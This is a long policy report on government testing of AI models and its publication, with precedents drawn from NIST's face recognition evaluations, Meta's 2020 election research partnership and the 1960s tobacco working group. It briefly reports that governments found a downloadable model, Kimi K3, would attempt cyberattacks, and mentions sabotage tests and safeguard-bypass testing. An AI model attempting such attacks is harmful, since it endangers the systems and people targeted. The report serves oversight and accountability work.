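Some secrecy is necessary. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order but accepts that a classified test keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Reporting weaknesses before they are repaired can also do harm, as can leaking test questions.

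These arguments justify withholding test questions, working attacks and weaknesses that a company hasn't fixed, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold everything else. In 2024 the two governments published detailed scores for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet while keeping the British biological findings private. The center could still publish which version it tested, for how long, on what subjects, and whether the company fixed the problems it found, since an attacker would learn little from any of this.

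The Kimi K3 report makes it harder to accept security as the full explanation for the halt. The governments publicly reported that a model anyone could download would attempt cyberattacks. A similar warning about a closed American model would be less useful to an attacker once the company had fixed the weakness. The administration may have a good reason for treating the two cases differently, such as a belief that people urgently needed to be warned about Kimi K3, but it hasn't given one.

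The public also loses a way to check the companies' statements. Readers know of the center's favorable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic, and the center has published nothing they can compare with Anthropic's summary.

The halt doesn't prevent companies from fixing what the testers find or officials from acting on it, and the center was still evaluating models internally in June. But if its tests were careless, or officials ignored a serious result, few people outside the government could notice.

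### Reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and wanted to protect current staff. The article does not name the office or describe any case in which the White House changed the center's findings.

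The obvious argument for this arrangement is that the center has been too weak. Its testers knew a good deal about Fable 5 in June but had little influence on what happened to it. People who report to the White House may be able to warn a senior official before a decision, instead of passing the warning up through NIST and the Commerce Department as before. Supporters also hope the connection would bring more money, although Congress would have to approve most of it.

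Critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings to please the industry. An official who disliked a company might also want its model to look more dangerous than it is, or might hold its tests to a higher standard than a competitor's. The administration has quarreled publicly with Anthropic, and the White House removed a director who had worked at the company. Published methods and scores would make either kind of interference easier to detect.

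The informality makes the problem worse because an informal request may leave no record. With a written reporting line, Congress could ask who saw a draft, what they changed and whether the center's scientists agreed. An acting director, or one who saw a predecessor dismissed after four days, would also find an informal request hard to refuse.

An institute can be close to political leaders and still publish its results. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has published unfavorable findings about leading American models, including GPT-6 Astra in September. But Britain has no leading developer of its own to protect, so its ministers have less reason to suppress such results.

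### Independence from companies and from politicians

A tester can be independent of the companies but not of politicians, so it needs separate protection from each. A company can influence testers by withholding its next model, restricting what they may publish or paying for their work. A politician can replace the director, cut the budget or forbid a report. Congress funds the US center annually, which gives it some protection from company pressure but none from political pressure. METR, the non-profit whose staff work inside Anthropic, is in the opposite position. The White House cannot dismiss its director, but Anthropic controls what its staff can see.

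Using both government and outside testers helps because no one person can easily silence both, but each must be able to publish enough for readers to compare their findings. In late 2026, the companies were giving outside testers more access, though contracts still limited what some of them could report. The government's own testers had largely stopped publishing results.

The House bill would write the center's duties into law, making it harder for a president to abolish or sideline it. But a law that only listed its tasks would leave the White House free to keep the results secret. Congress could also give the director a fixed term and require the center to publish a summary of each test within, say, 60 days of a model's release. The center could omit classified details and unfixed weaknesses, provided it told Congress what it left out and who decided to omit it.

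## A precedent at NIST: testing companies' face recognition algorithms

NIST, the agency that houses the US center, also tests face recognition software from private companies and publishes the results under each company's name. Companies enter voluntarily, as they do with tests of AI models, but entering means giving up control over publication. The halt on the US center's model assessments does not seem to have affected this older program, which released new results in September, October and November 2026.

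### How the tests work

A face recognition algorithm turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the list from another photo, and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the system treats the two photos as showing the same person. A false match occurs when the system matches photos of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so a tester has to report both.

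NIST runs two main tests. In verification, the algorithm compares two photos, as when a border gate checks a traveler against a passport. In identification, it searches for one face in a database of up to 12 million people.

NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes one of the newer tests, which is free and open to developers worldwide. To enter, a developer signs an agreement, fits its software to a standard interface, runs it through a validation package, encrypts it and sends it to NIST. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency then confirms that the software gives the same outputs on its machines as on the developer's, times it, runs the full test, and writes and publishes the report.

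The developer sends NIST compiled software, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read, so NIST does not learn how the algorithm works. The developer never sees the test photos, which come from government collections such as mugshots and visa applications.

NIST learns less this way than the UK institute learned from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, when the institute could read classifier scores and talk to engineers. NIST can measure errors but usually cannot explain them. However, it runs the software itself, so it does not have to trust the company's account of what was tested.

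### The terms of entry

For the identification test, NIST's January 2021 *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* is four pages long and the same for every company. NIST has since renamed the program the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, but its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) explains that the procedures for taking part stayed the same.

Companies cannot enter anonymously, and NIST "will publish all results obtained" with the organization's name. A company can withdraw without being mentioned in the reports only until NIST receives its software, and the agreement has no procedure for withdrawing after that. NIST tells the company its results, but the company has no right to edit, delay or block them. The company can make recommendations, which NIST may ignore, and it promises not to bring claims against the government over the test.

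In return, NIST agrees to protect the software as confidential business information, use it only for the agreed test, and not share it without written permission. The company may advertise its results if it states that they are not an endorsement by NIST and links to the program's website.

A company can still soften the effect of a bad score. It decides when to enter, and it can submit again after four months. In 2019 NIST removed three older algorithms from its verification report because their developers had submitted newer ones and its policy was to list two per developer (NIST 2020). The submitted software also does not have to be a product on sale, so a company could earn a high rank with a prototype and sell something else, much as an AI company might release a model that differs from the snapshot a government tested.

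### The 2019 study of demographic differences

Two studies had found that software for guessing a person's sex worked badly on black women, and by 2019 many people were citing them as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. NIST set out to measure whether recognition algorithms had similar problems. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from American mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had records of race, so for the other collections NIST used country of birth as a rough substitute, choosing 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

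False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The main patterns in false matches were:

- In the high-quality application photos, rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans.
- In the mugshots, rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians.
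- Women had rates two to five times as high as men.
- Children and elderly people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

Several algorithms from China were exceptions, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the choice of training photos matters, though Grother and colleagues did not test this. Some identification algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable gap in false matches. This was perhaps the most useful result for a buyer, because it showed that large gaps were avoidable. The report came with more than 1,200 pages of charts, usually with a separate chart for each algorithm.

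Some people reacted to the study by asking why anyone should care about such tiny error rates. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* answers with an example. Suppose a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men, and the algorithm never confuses a woman with a man. If someone searches for a woman who is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match is

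1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>20,000</sup> ≈ 0.18.

For a man it is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)<sup>80,000</sup> ≈ 0.008.

The woman is more than 20 times as likely to be mistaken for someone else, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

The study soon became part of a political argument. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, stressed that the most accurate algorithms showed no significant bias. It cited 17 leading verification algorithms with false non-match rates of at most 0.49% for black women and 0.85% for white men. Grother and colleagues did expect more accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps between groups. But ITIF's example covers false non-matches, and NIST had found the large gaps in false matches. Readers could check this because NIST had published both kinds of error for each named algorithm.

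### What changed afterward

NIST had been giving developers of verification algorithms data on demographic gaps since 2017. It suspected that developers cared more about reducing false non-matches overall than about narrowing those gaps, so in 2019 it planned to start reporting results in a way that would push them toward equal false match rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists each verification algorithm's lowest and highest false match rates among demographic groups, the ratio between them, and a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every group has the same rate.

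A follow-up report in July 2022 found that bias had decreased, though it was hard to measure by how much, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. In December 2025 NIST wrote that some developers had addressed the gaps, but that leading algorithms still generally had error rates that differed between demographic groups. One algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons, and Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000.

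Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) analyzes the September 2026 results. West Africans had the highest disparity of any regional group for 97.3% of algorithms, and women had a higher disparity than men for 98.8%. The median Gini coefficient was 0.62 and the lowest was 0.25. The gaps therefore persist after seven years of publicity, though buyers can now avoid the worst algorithms if they check the results.

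Overall accuracy has improved greatly. In an example from *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily. Neural networks would have brought much of this progress without NIST, so it is hard to say how much its rankings contributed.

The program is now large. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* draws on a dataset of more than 1,200 verification algorithms from over 400 developers. NIST closed the identification test to submissions on October 30, 2026, to add new photos and a stricter entry rule, and planned to reopen it on November 30. A new entrant must first submit a verification algorithm that misses no more than 2.5% of genuine matches when its false match rate is one in a million.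 About three in ten algorithms tested at that false match rate do not meet the 2.5% limit.

### Why companies accept a public ranking

Companies enter because their customers read the results. In August 2026 IDEMIA (2026) announced that it ranked first in most of NIST's identification scenarios, including searches of a database of 12 million people, and recommended its technology to governments for border control and police work. It also advertised its place in the "top tier" for fairness in false matches, which NIST had exposed as a weakness across the industry in 2019.

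A supplier that doesn't take part in NIST's test has no score to show a border agency, and the agency may wonder why. The test also gives unknown companies a free chance to compete with established ones. TrueSight Laboratories, a newcomer, tied for the lead in several verification tests with its first algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

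Hundreds of developers take part in NIST's testing, so it could continue if any one of them withdrew. NIST therefore also has less reason to be tactful than the UK institute, which depends on a handful of companies.

NIST cannot take a bad algorithm off the market. It does not certify the algorithms it tests or decide who buys them, and other bodies have to act on what they learn. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years after finding that the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches. Such cases depend on how a shop or police force uses an algorithm, which a laboratory test of the software does not measure.

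### How far the comparison carries to AI models

NIST knows in nearly every case whether two photos show the same person, so it can score millions of answers automatically. Some tests of AI models are almost as easy to score, such as a hacking challenge in which the model must obtain a hidden file. Others, such as the UK institute's sabotage tests, require judgment to score. The results of safeguard tests also depend on the skill and patience of the testers trying to get past the safeguards, so two companies' results are comparable only if the testers put similar effort into both.

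Even for face recognition, no single ranking works for every use. The leading algorithms miss about 0.15% of genuine matches between visa and border photos, but nearly 4% when the second photo comes from a self-service kiosk. A general-purpose AI model has far more uses than a face recognition algorithm, so a single safety score would leave out most of what matters. Narrower rankings are feasible, as FAR.AI's leaderboard for safeguards shows.

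NIST requires a face recognition algorithm to process a photo in under two seconds on a single processor core. A large AI model needs much more hardware, but a government can afford it. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to hold its weights, or 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

The harder problem is that a company will rarely hand over the weights of its best model, because anyone who copied them would have the whole product. Testers therefore usually send their questions to the company's servers and have to trust the company not to reuse the questions. NIST doesn't need that trust in its face recognition tests because the photos stay on its own computers. Testing in classified facilities, which the US center's agreements allow for, might protect both sides' secrets if companies are willing to install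 their models there.

Publication is also riskier, because a working jailbreak could help an attacker the same day, whereas knowing that an algorithm has a high false match rate for elderly women would do little to help a criminal get through a particular border gate. But this risk is seldom a reason to withhold the score as well as the jailbreak method.

### What government testers could copy

Several of NIST's rules would need only modest changes:

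| NIST's rule | A version for AI models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company accepts publication under its name before the test | The same, except for working attacks, unfixed weaknesses and classified details | A company can refuse to take part |
| Every company faces the same hidden test | Private questions that testers replace regularly, and equal hours for attacks on safeguards | Questions may leak through the company's servers |
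| No unrecorded withdrawal after NIST has the software | A public list of the models received, with dates, once they are on sale | Companies may submit fewer models |
| A company that cites its results adds a disclaimer and a link | The same wording in every system card | Almost none |

The disclaimer would be the easiest to adopt, and it would make readers less likely to mistake a government test for approval. A required link would also help if it led to the testers' own account of which version they examined, for how long, and what they found.

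Publication without company approval would be more valuable but harder to obtain. NIST can insist on it because a supplier without a score may lose sales. A leading AI company can find plenty of customers without a government test, so a testing body that copied only this rule might receive fewer models.

Governments could change that through their own purchases. Biometric Update advises buyers of face recognition to ask for results from the NIST test closest to their conditions and to tie the contract to the exact version tested. Starting with its next contract for an AI assistant, the British government could likewise require published test results for the version on offer, and a new test if the supplier later changes the model or loosens its safeguards.

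## A precedent from social media: Meta's 2020 election study

NIST can run a company's face recognition algorithm on its own computers, but nobody outside Meta can do the same with Facebook or Instagram feeds, because those depend on software and records of users' behavior that only Meta holds. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, let 17 academics study how the two platforms affected that year's US presidential election. The academics had the final say on what they published. An independent observer found their work sound but advised against using the arrangement as a model.

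### Who did what

Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* recounts that Meta took so long to supply data to Social Science One, an earlier attempt at such research, that the project's biggest backers quit. Meta later turned out to have accidentally given the researchers faulty data.

The new project began when Meta's researchers approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a release from the Center for Social Media and Politics, which Tucker co-directs, sets out the main rules. Michael Wagner, the project's observer, added details in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

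| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the academics | Stroud and Tucker, who picked the other 15 |
| Paying for the study | Meta, though the academics took no money from it |
| Proposing questions and designs | The academics; Meta could refuse on legal, privacy or practical grounds |
| Collecting data | Meta on its platforms; NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, through surveys |
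| Handling individual users' raw data | Meta's researchers |
| Final decisions on analysis and text | The academic lead authors |

The two sides also preregistered the studies, writing down their hypotheses and methods in advance, so that readers could check whether the researchers had dropped an unwelcome result or changed the question to fit the findings. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, confirms that Meta could not block any result.

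Academics who work with a social media company often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. The academics in this study refused Meta's money, so they were financially independent but had to rely on the company for the evidence. They could read the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it, but they never had individual users' records on their own computers.

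### The chronological feed experiment

Facebook's algorithm normally chooses which posts a user sees first. Critics have blamed such ranking for polarizing Americans, and some have proposed going back to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the experiment that tested this idea, and *Science* published the results in July 2023.

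Meta invited American adults to join the experiment through messages at the top of their feeds. The experiment included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who agreed to take part. The team randomly gave some of them a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and left the others with the usual algorithm. Participants answered surveys about politics before and during the experiment (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

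The feeds changed a great deal. The chronological figures in the first three rows below follow from the percentage changes in the academics' release.

| Share of a participant's Facebook feed | Algorithmic | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Content from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
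| Content from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |

People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the algorithmic feed. Their daily use was 37% above the average American user's, compared with 73% above for the algorithmic group. On Instagram, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 22%, and uncivil content did not fall.

The team found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one. It also had no significant effect on how far apart people were on the issues, how much they knew about politics, or whether they said they had voted. The researchers had predicted that the feed would reduce polarization.

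### What three months could show

The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, which sounds very sensitive. But Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Suppose that Facebook's algorithm was now causing all of that growth, and that switching it off simply stopped the growth. Over three months the difference would be

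0.021 × 0.25 ≈ 0.005 standard deviations,

or about a sixth of what the experiment could detect. The supposition is far-fetched, since polarization was growing long before Facebook existed. It does show that the experiment could rule out a quick effect of moderate size but not a slow one that builds up over years.

The experiment also changed participants' feeds but not their friends' feeds, so the algorithm still influenced what those friends saw and shared. If ranking makes politicians and news outlets angrier because anger gets attention, everyone in the experiment was exposed to the effect, whichever feed they had. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes this argument about such experiments in general and proposes combining them with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do.

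Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same, and suggested that the experiment might have been too short or that people had too many other sources of information. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was less careful. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), he wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization or have meaningful effects on political attitudes.

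Wagner thought this went beyond what the papers showed, and the editors of *Science* objected to it too. He also pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested. The agreement gave the academics control of their text, but it could not stop Meta from describing their findings in its own way to a much larger audience.

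### "Independence by permission"

Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched the project from June 2020. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours observing, and interviewed 41 people on the two research teams. *Science* published his assessment, "Independence by permission", alongside the first papers. He called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking", but he also concluded that "independence by permission is not independent at all", which Times Higher Education quotes in *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*

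He objected mostly to the choices made before the analysis. Some academics wanted to design new changes to the feed and test whether they reduced polarization or helped people recognize true statements. Meta was willing to switch off existing features or let people leave the platform for a while, but it refused to let outsiders design anything that might create new engineering work. The experiments could therefore show what happened when Facebook took something away, but not whether a better feed was possible.

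Meta's decision not to run this kind of experiment was a real loss. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) later ran one on X, without X's cooperation, and reported it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a language model to rerank posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 people for 10 days during the 2024 campaign, and this changed affective polarization. The experiment was much smaller than Meta's, and X is a different platform, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a specific change to the feed may affect polarization even if replacing the whole algorithm does not.

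Wagner also doubted that the academics learned everything relevant. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would probably not volunteer anything. In one case the academics asked for network data, which shows who is connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that they could have used network data after all, and that another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

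Wagner and several of the researchers told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta supplied virtually all the data the researchers requested. Both accounts can be true, because people who have never seen the inside of a company do not know what to request. The fact that a company grants most requests is therefore only weak evidence of openness.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first, as University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* also reports. The academics agreed. There was a good scientific reason for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyze and leading journals favor them. But the first papers got the headlines, and those mostly suggested that Facebook was not to blame for the state of American politics. A less flattering result came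 out in April 2025, when the project reported that people who left Facebook for six weeks before the election felt slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Wagner saw no sign that Meta altered a finding, and the academics won their arguments about methods when they wanted to. Meta instead influenced what the academics could study, what they knew to ask for, and what the public heard about first.

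### The changes Meta made during the study

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a different problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter published in *Science* in September 2024. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the 2020 election, which the feed paper had not reported. These changes, which the company called "break-glass" measures, were meant to limit the spread of false claims of voter fraud and similar material, and some were in force during the experiment.

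That matters because the experiment used the algorithmic feed as its baseline. Guess and colleagues had found that people saw less content from untrustworthy sources with the algorithm than without it. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, but part of that protection might have come from temporary measures that Meta later withdrew.

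*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) explains how some of the 63 measures worked. Dean Jackson had helped write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of them. Under one, Facebook cut a post's distribution by 60% if its software was 60% confident that the post was hate speech or incitement. Another reduced the reach of publishers with low scores for news quality. Meta ended several of the measures on November 30 or in early December and brought them back after the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The algorithm in the experiment therefore changed more than once while the team was treating it as a single algorithm.

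Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a separate Meta dataset of views of links to more than a thousand news sources. Meta had no part in their study. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021 than in the rest of the year around the experiment.

Their figure makes a rough correction possible. The experiment lasted 91 days, 51 of them from election day onward. Suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% on those 51 days and did nothing to the chronological feed, which has no ranking to adjust. Without them, the algorithmic feed's share would have been

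2.6% ÷ ((40 + 51 × 0.76) / 91) ≈ 3.0%.

The chronological feed, at 4.4%, would then have contained about 46% more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one, compared with the 69% the experiment found. If the measures had been in force for all 91 days, the figure would be about 28%. That is possible, because another paper from the project found that views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, at about the time Meta was introducing the measures.

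On these assumptions, the emergency measures account for between a quarter and a half of the gap, though the true figure could lie outside that range. Bagchi and colleagues classed whole news sources as untrustworthy, while the experiment's measure was based on who had posted the content. They also compared one period with another, without a control group, so their estimate mixes the effect of the measures with anything else that changed after the election. They acknowledge that a surge in false claims at the time could have hidden part of the effect.

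### The reply, and what survives

The experimenters stood by their process and results. They said they had always presented the findings as more complicated than Meta suggested. Their paper had warned that the results might differ with another ranking system. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, decided the paper needed no correction but published an editorial so that people who cited it would know of the concern, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposts a *Wall Street Journal* report.

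Thorp's decision seems right. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, because the two groups differed only in their feeds, and the paper accurately reports what happened to them. But the general warning that a different algorithm might give different results was too vague. A reader would not guess from it that the company was changing this algorithm during the experiment. The press had reported in October 2020 that emergency measures existed, so the paper could have mentioned them in a sentence.

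The finding about attitudes is better supported than the finding about misinformation. Whatever caused the gap, people with the chronological feed saw more from untrustworthy sources for three months, and their opinions did not measurably change. But they also saw less incivility and spent less time on Facebook, so several effects may have cancelled out. Nobody compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook used in an ordinary month, either. The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that replacing Facebook's election-season algorithm for three months did not measurably change the politics of the people who agreed to take part.

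Other scientists can check some of this by applying for access to the study's data, which the University of Michigan released on the day the first papers appeared (ICPSR, *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*, 2023). They can't check what the 63 measures did, because Meta has not published the full list. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* also objects that findings are hard to replicate when researchers rely on a platform's own categories. In one of the first four papers, for example, Meta's software classified users as liberal or conservative.

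### A feed compared with an AI model

Only the owner can give outside researchers access to Facebook's algorithm or a closed AI model, and the owner can change either at any time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) shows how fast this happens. Average reactions to news outlets' posts fell from about 1,790 to 1,190 around one change to the feed and from 845 to 520 around another, then rose from 633 to 1,193 after Meta stopped reducing the visibility of news. By the time the results of the 2020 study appeared, the product they described no longer existed. Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies.

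Government testers of AI are better off in this respect. A company can freeze a snapshot of a model for them, which Meta could hardly have done with its feed during a disputed election. They can also put the same questions to the next version of the model, but nobody can hold the 2020 election again. And they keep the model's answers themselves instead of relying on the company for the raw data, as the academics had to rely on Meta.

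A snapshot of the model doesn't freeze the classifiers around it, which resemble Facebook's emergency measures. If a company tightened them on the third day of a five-day test, the testers might credit the model with a refusal that came from a temporary filter. In the Meta study, the academics preregistered their side of the experiment, but Meta had no duty to register its own. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms. The AI equivalent would be for the company to give testers a dated list of every change to the model and its safeguards during the test, which the testers would publish in outline.

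Meta's publication terms were better than most of the terms AI companies offered embedded assessors in 2026, because no company lawyer could remove a conclusion from the academics' papers. But the academics did not fully control the research questions, and it is also unclear whether the UK institute did in its work with Anthropic.

The outsiders in 2020 were academics, not government researchers. Universities were the right partners for this subject, because people might reasonably object to a government studying their political opinions through their private Facebook accounts. But the academics could only publish what they found, and Meta was free to ignore it, whereas a government can respond to findings by changing the law.

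A company that grants access can also end it whenever it wishes. Jackson notes that there was no such partnership for the 2024 election and that Meta had made its platforms harder to study. The dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used to find the problem had not been updated since 2022. Wagner wants regulations that would give researchers raw data and protect company scientists who speak openly about what happens inside. Protecting those scientists would cost governments very little, and it would address the weakness Wagner describes best, which is that outsiders can ask only about what they already know exists.

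## Two precedents in public health: tobacco and air pollution

Meta's academic partners controlled what they published but had much less say in what they could study. Two older American partnerships in public health divided those powers differently. From 1968 until about 1977, government and tobacco company scientists served together on the Tobacco Working Group, a committee that looked for a less harmful cigarette. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, takes money from both the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers for research on air pollution, but its own committees choose the studies.

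### The search for a less hazardous cigarette

In 1967 the US Surgeon General called smoking the most important cause of chronic lung diseases other than cancer. The next year, according to a National Academies timeline, the government's National Cancer Institute set up a Less Hazardous Cigarette Working Group. The group became the Tobacco Working Group, which planned work for the institute's Smoking and Health Program. *Science, industry, and tobacco harm reduction* (Parascandola, 2005) examines the role of tobacco company scientists in that program from 1964 to 1980.

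Two former chairmen of the group, Carl Baker and Gio Batta Gori, discussed it in an interview for NIH (1996), the government's medical research agency. They were recalling events from 20 to 30 years earlier, and Gori had since held a post paid for by the tobacco industry, so their accounts should be read with some caution.

Baker said the group wanted to make cigarettes less hazardous because people seemed unlikely to stop smoking. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the cancer institute invited the manufacturers because they had the knowledge of cigarette making that it lacked and would have to produce any new design. The institute expected them to cooperate if it approached them positively, and it assumed they wanted to promote safer cigarettes. The same paper describes a parallel program against tooth decay that looked for ways to make sugar less harmful.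 Its leaders dealt with the sugar industry while planning it.

The cancer institute needed the companies' knowledge and factories. But a company that marketed a cigarette as safer would be admitting that its other brands were more harmful, so its interests only partly matched the institute's.

### What the company scientists would discuss

Senior scientists from Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard, and Liggett and Myers joined the group. American Tobacco attended some meetings as an observer. The other members worked for universities, the government and a consulting firm. Baker remembered the first meeting as "utter chaos" because the members argued about whether smoking causes lung cancer. The company scientists could not admit that it did, and many of the others thought the question needed no more evidence.

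Baker dropped the subject. He asked members to review what was known about particular topics for the second meeting, which went well. The company scientists had sent letters saying they were taking part as private citizens, which Gori attributed to their lawyers.

Avoiding the argument let the work begin. It also let the companies assist a government cancer program without conceding that their product caused cancer.

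The company scientists taught the others a great deal about the chemistry and manufacture of cigarettes. Baker said they would never discuss biology, and he got the impression that they had no information about it. He also noticed, though he couldn't prove it, that they became more negative whenever the group talked about cutting nicotine below a certain level. He decided the group would get nowhere by pressing them.

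Gori remembered little discussion of nicotine before about 1975. He said the group had followed the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which described nicotine as probably harmless in the amounts smokers took in. Baker had chaired only the early meetings, so his memory conflicts with Gori's.

Nicotine was the most important thing the group left aside. Public health scientists in the 1960s and 1970s regarded dependence on smoking as mainly psychological and social. Parascandola (2011), in *Tobacco Harm Reduction and the Evolution of Nicotine Dependence*, argues that this limited understanding of addiction made it hard for them to judge the effects of weaker cigarettes. People who smoke to get nicotine may smoke a weaker cigarette more intensely.

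### Low-tar cigarettes

Baker planned to divide cigarette making into steps and look for a small improvement in each. The group considered the tobacco strain, fertilizer, storage, size of the cut pieces, paper and filter. To compare the results, researchers painted tar on the skin of mice and looked for tumors. Tar from reconstituted sheet, a manufactured form of tobacco, caused fewer cancers. Researchers at one hospital also made cigarettes from lettuce, spinach and cabbage.

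Changing the tar helped only slightly, and by 1975 Gori wanted to reduce the amount instead. From data on smokers' health, he had estimated a threshold of about 70 milligrams of tar a day, below which smoking might carry little extra risk. That estimate helps explain the appeal of low-tar cigarettes. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective and Lessons Learned* counts cigarettes with up to 15 milligrams of tar as low-yield. A smoker would reach the threshold with the fifth 15-milligram cigarette, but only with the 35th at the 2 milligrams that the brand Now advertised in 1976.

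But the advertised figures came from a standard test, and smokers vary in how deeply they inhale. A smoker who drew three times the stated tar from each Now cigarette would reach 70 milligrams after 12 cigarettes. The National Academies concluded that low-tar cigarettes had not reduced disease in proportion to their stated yields. Smokers compensated to get more nicotine, and the newer cigarettes also contained higher concentrations of some carcinogens.

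The evidence on whether low-tar cigarettes are less harmful is mixed but mostly discouraging. One review found a modestly lower risk of lung cancer among low-tar smokers and no difference in heart disease. Another study compared two large groups of Americans, one followed from 1959 to 1965 and the other from 1982 to 1988. Average tar fell substantially between the two periods, but the added risk of lung cancer and heart disease from smoking did not.

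Low-yield brands nevertheless grew from 2% of the American cigarette market in 1967 to 82% in 1998. In a 1980 industry-sponsored survey, more than a third of people who smoked them said their brand did not significantly increase the risk of disease. Some of those people might otherwise have tried to quit.

Gori gave the working group most of the credit for the companies' switch to low tar. That is probably too generous, since the companies had been advertising claims about tar since 1942. Still, a government program that treated lower tar as progress made those claims more believable.

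At least one of the program's large studies was never published. Researchers fed beagles a high-cholesterol diet and exposed them for two and a half years to smoke with different amounts of nicotine and carbon monoxide. They expected higher doses of either to do more damage to the arteries, but the dogs that received the most of both had the least damage. Gori called the result anticlimactic and did not say who decided against publishing it. The result would hardly have embarrassed the tobacco companies, so they probably did not veto publication. Because the study went unpublished, other scientists lost the chance to find out whether the result was a fluke or beagles were a poor guide to people.

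### How the program ended

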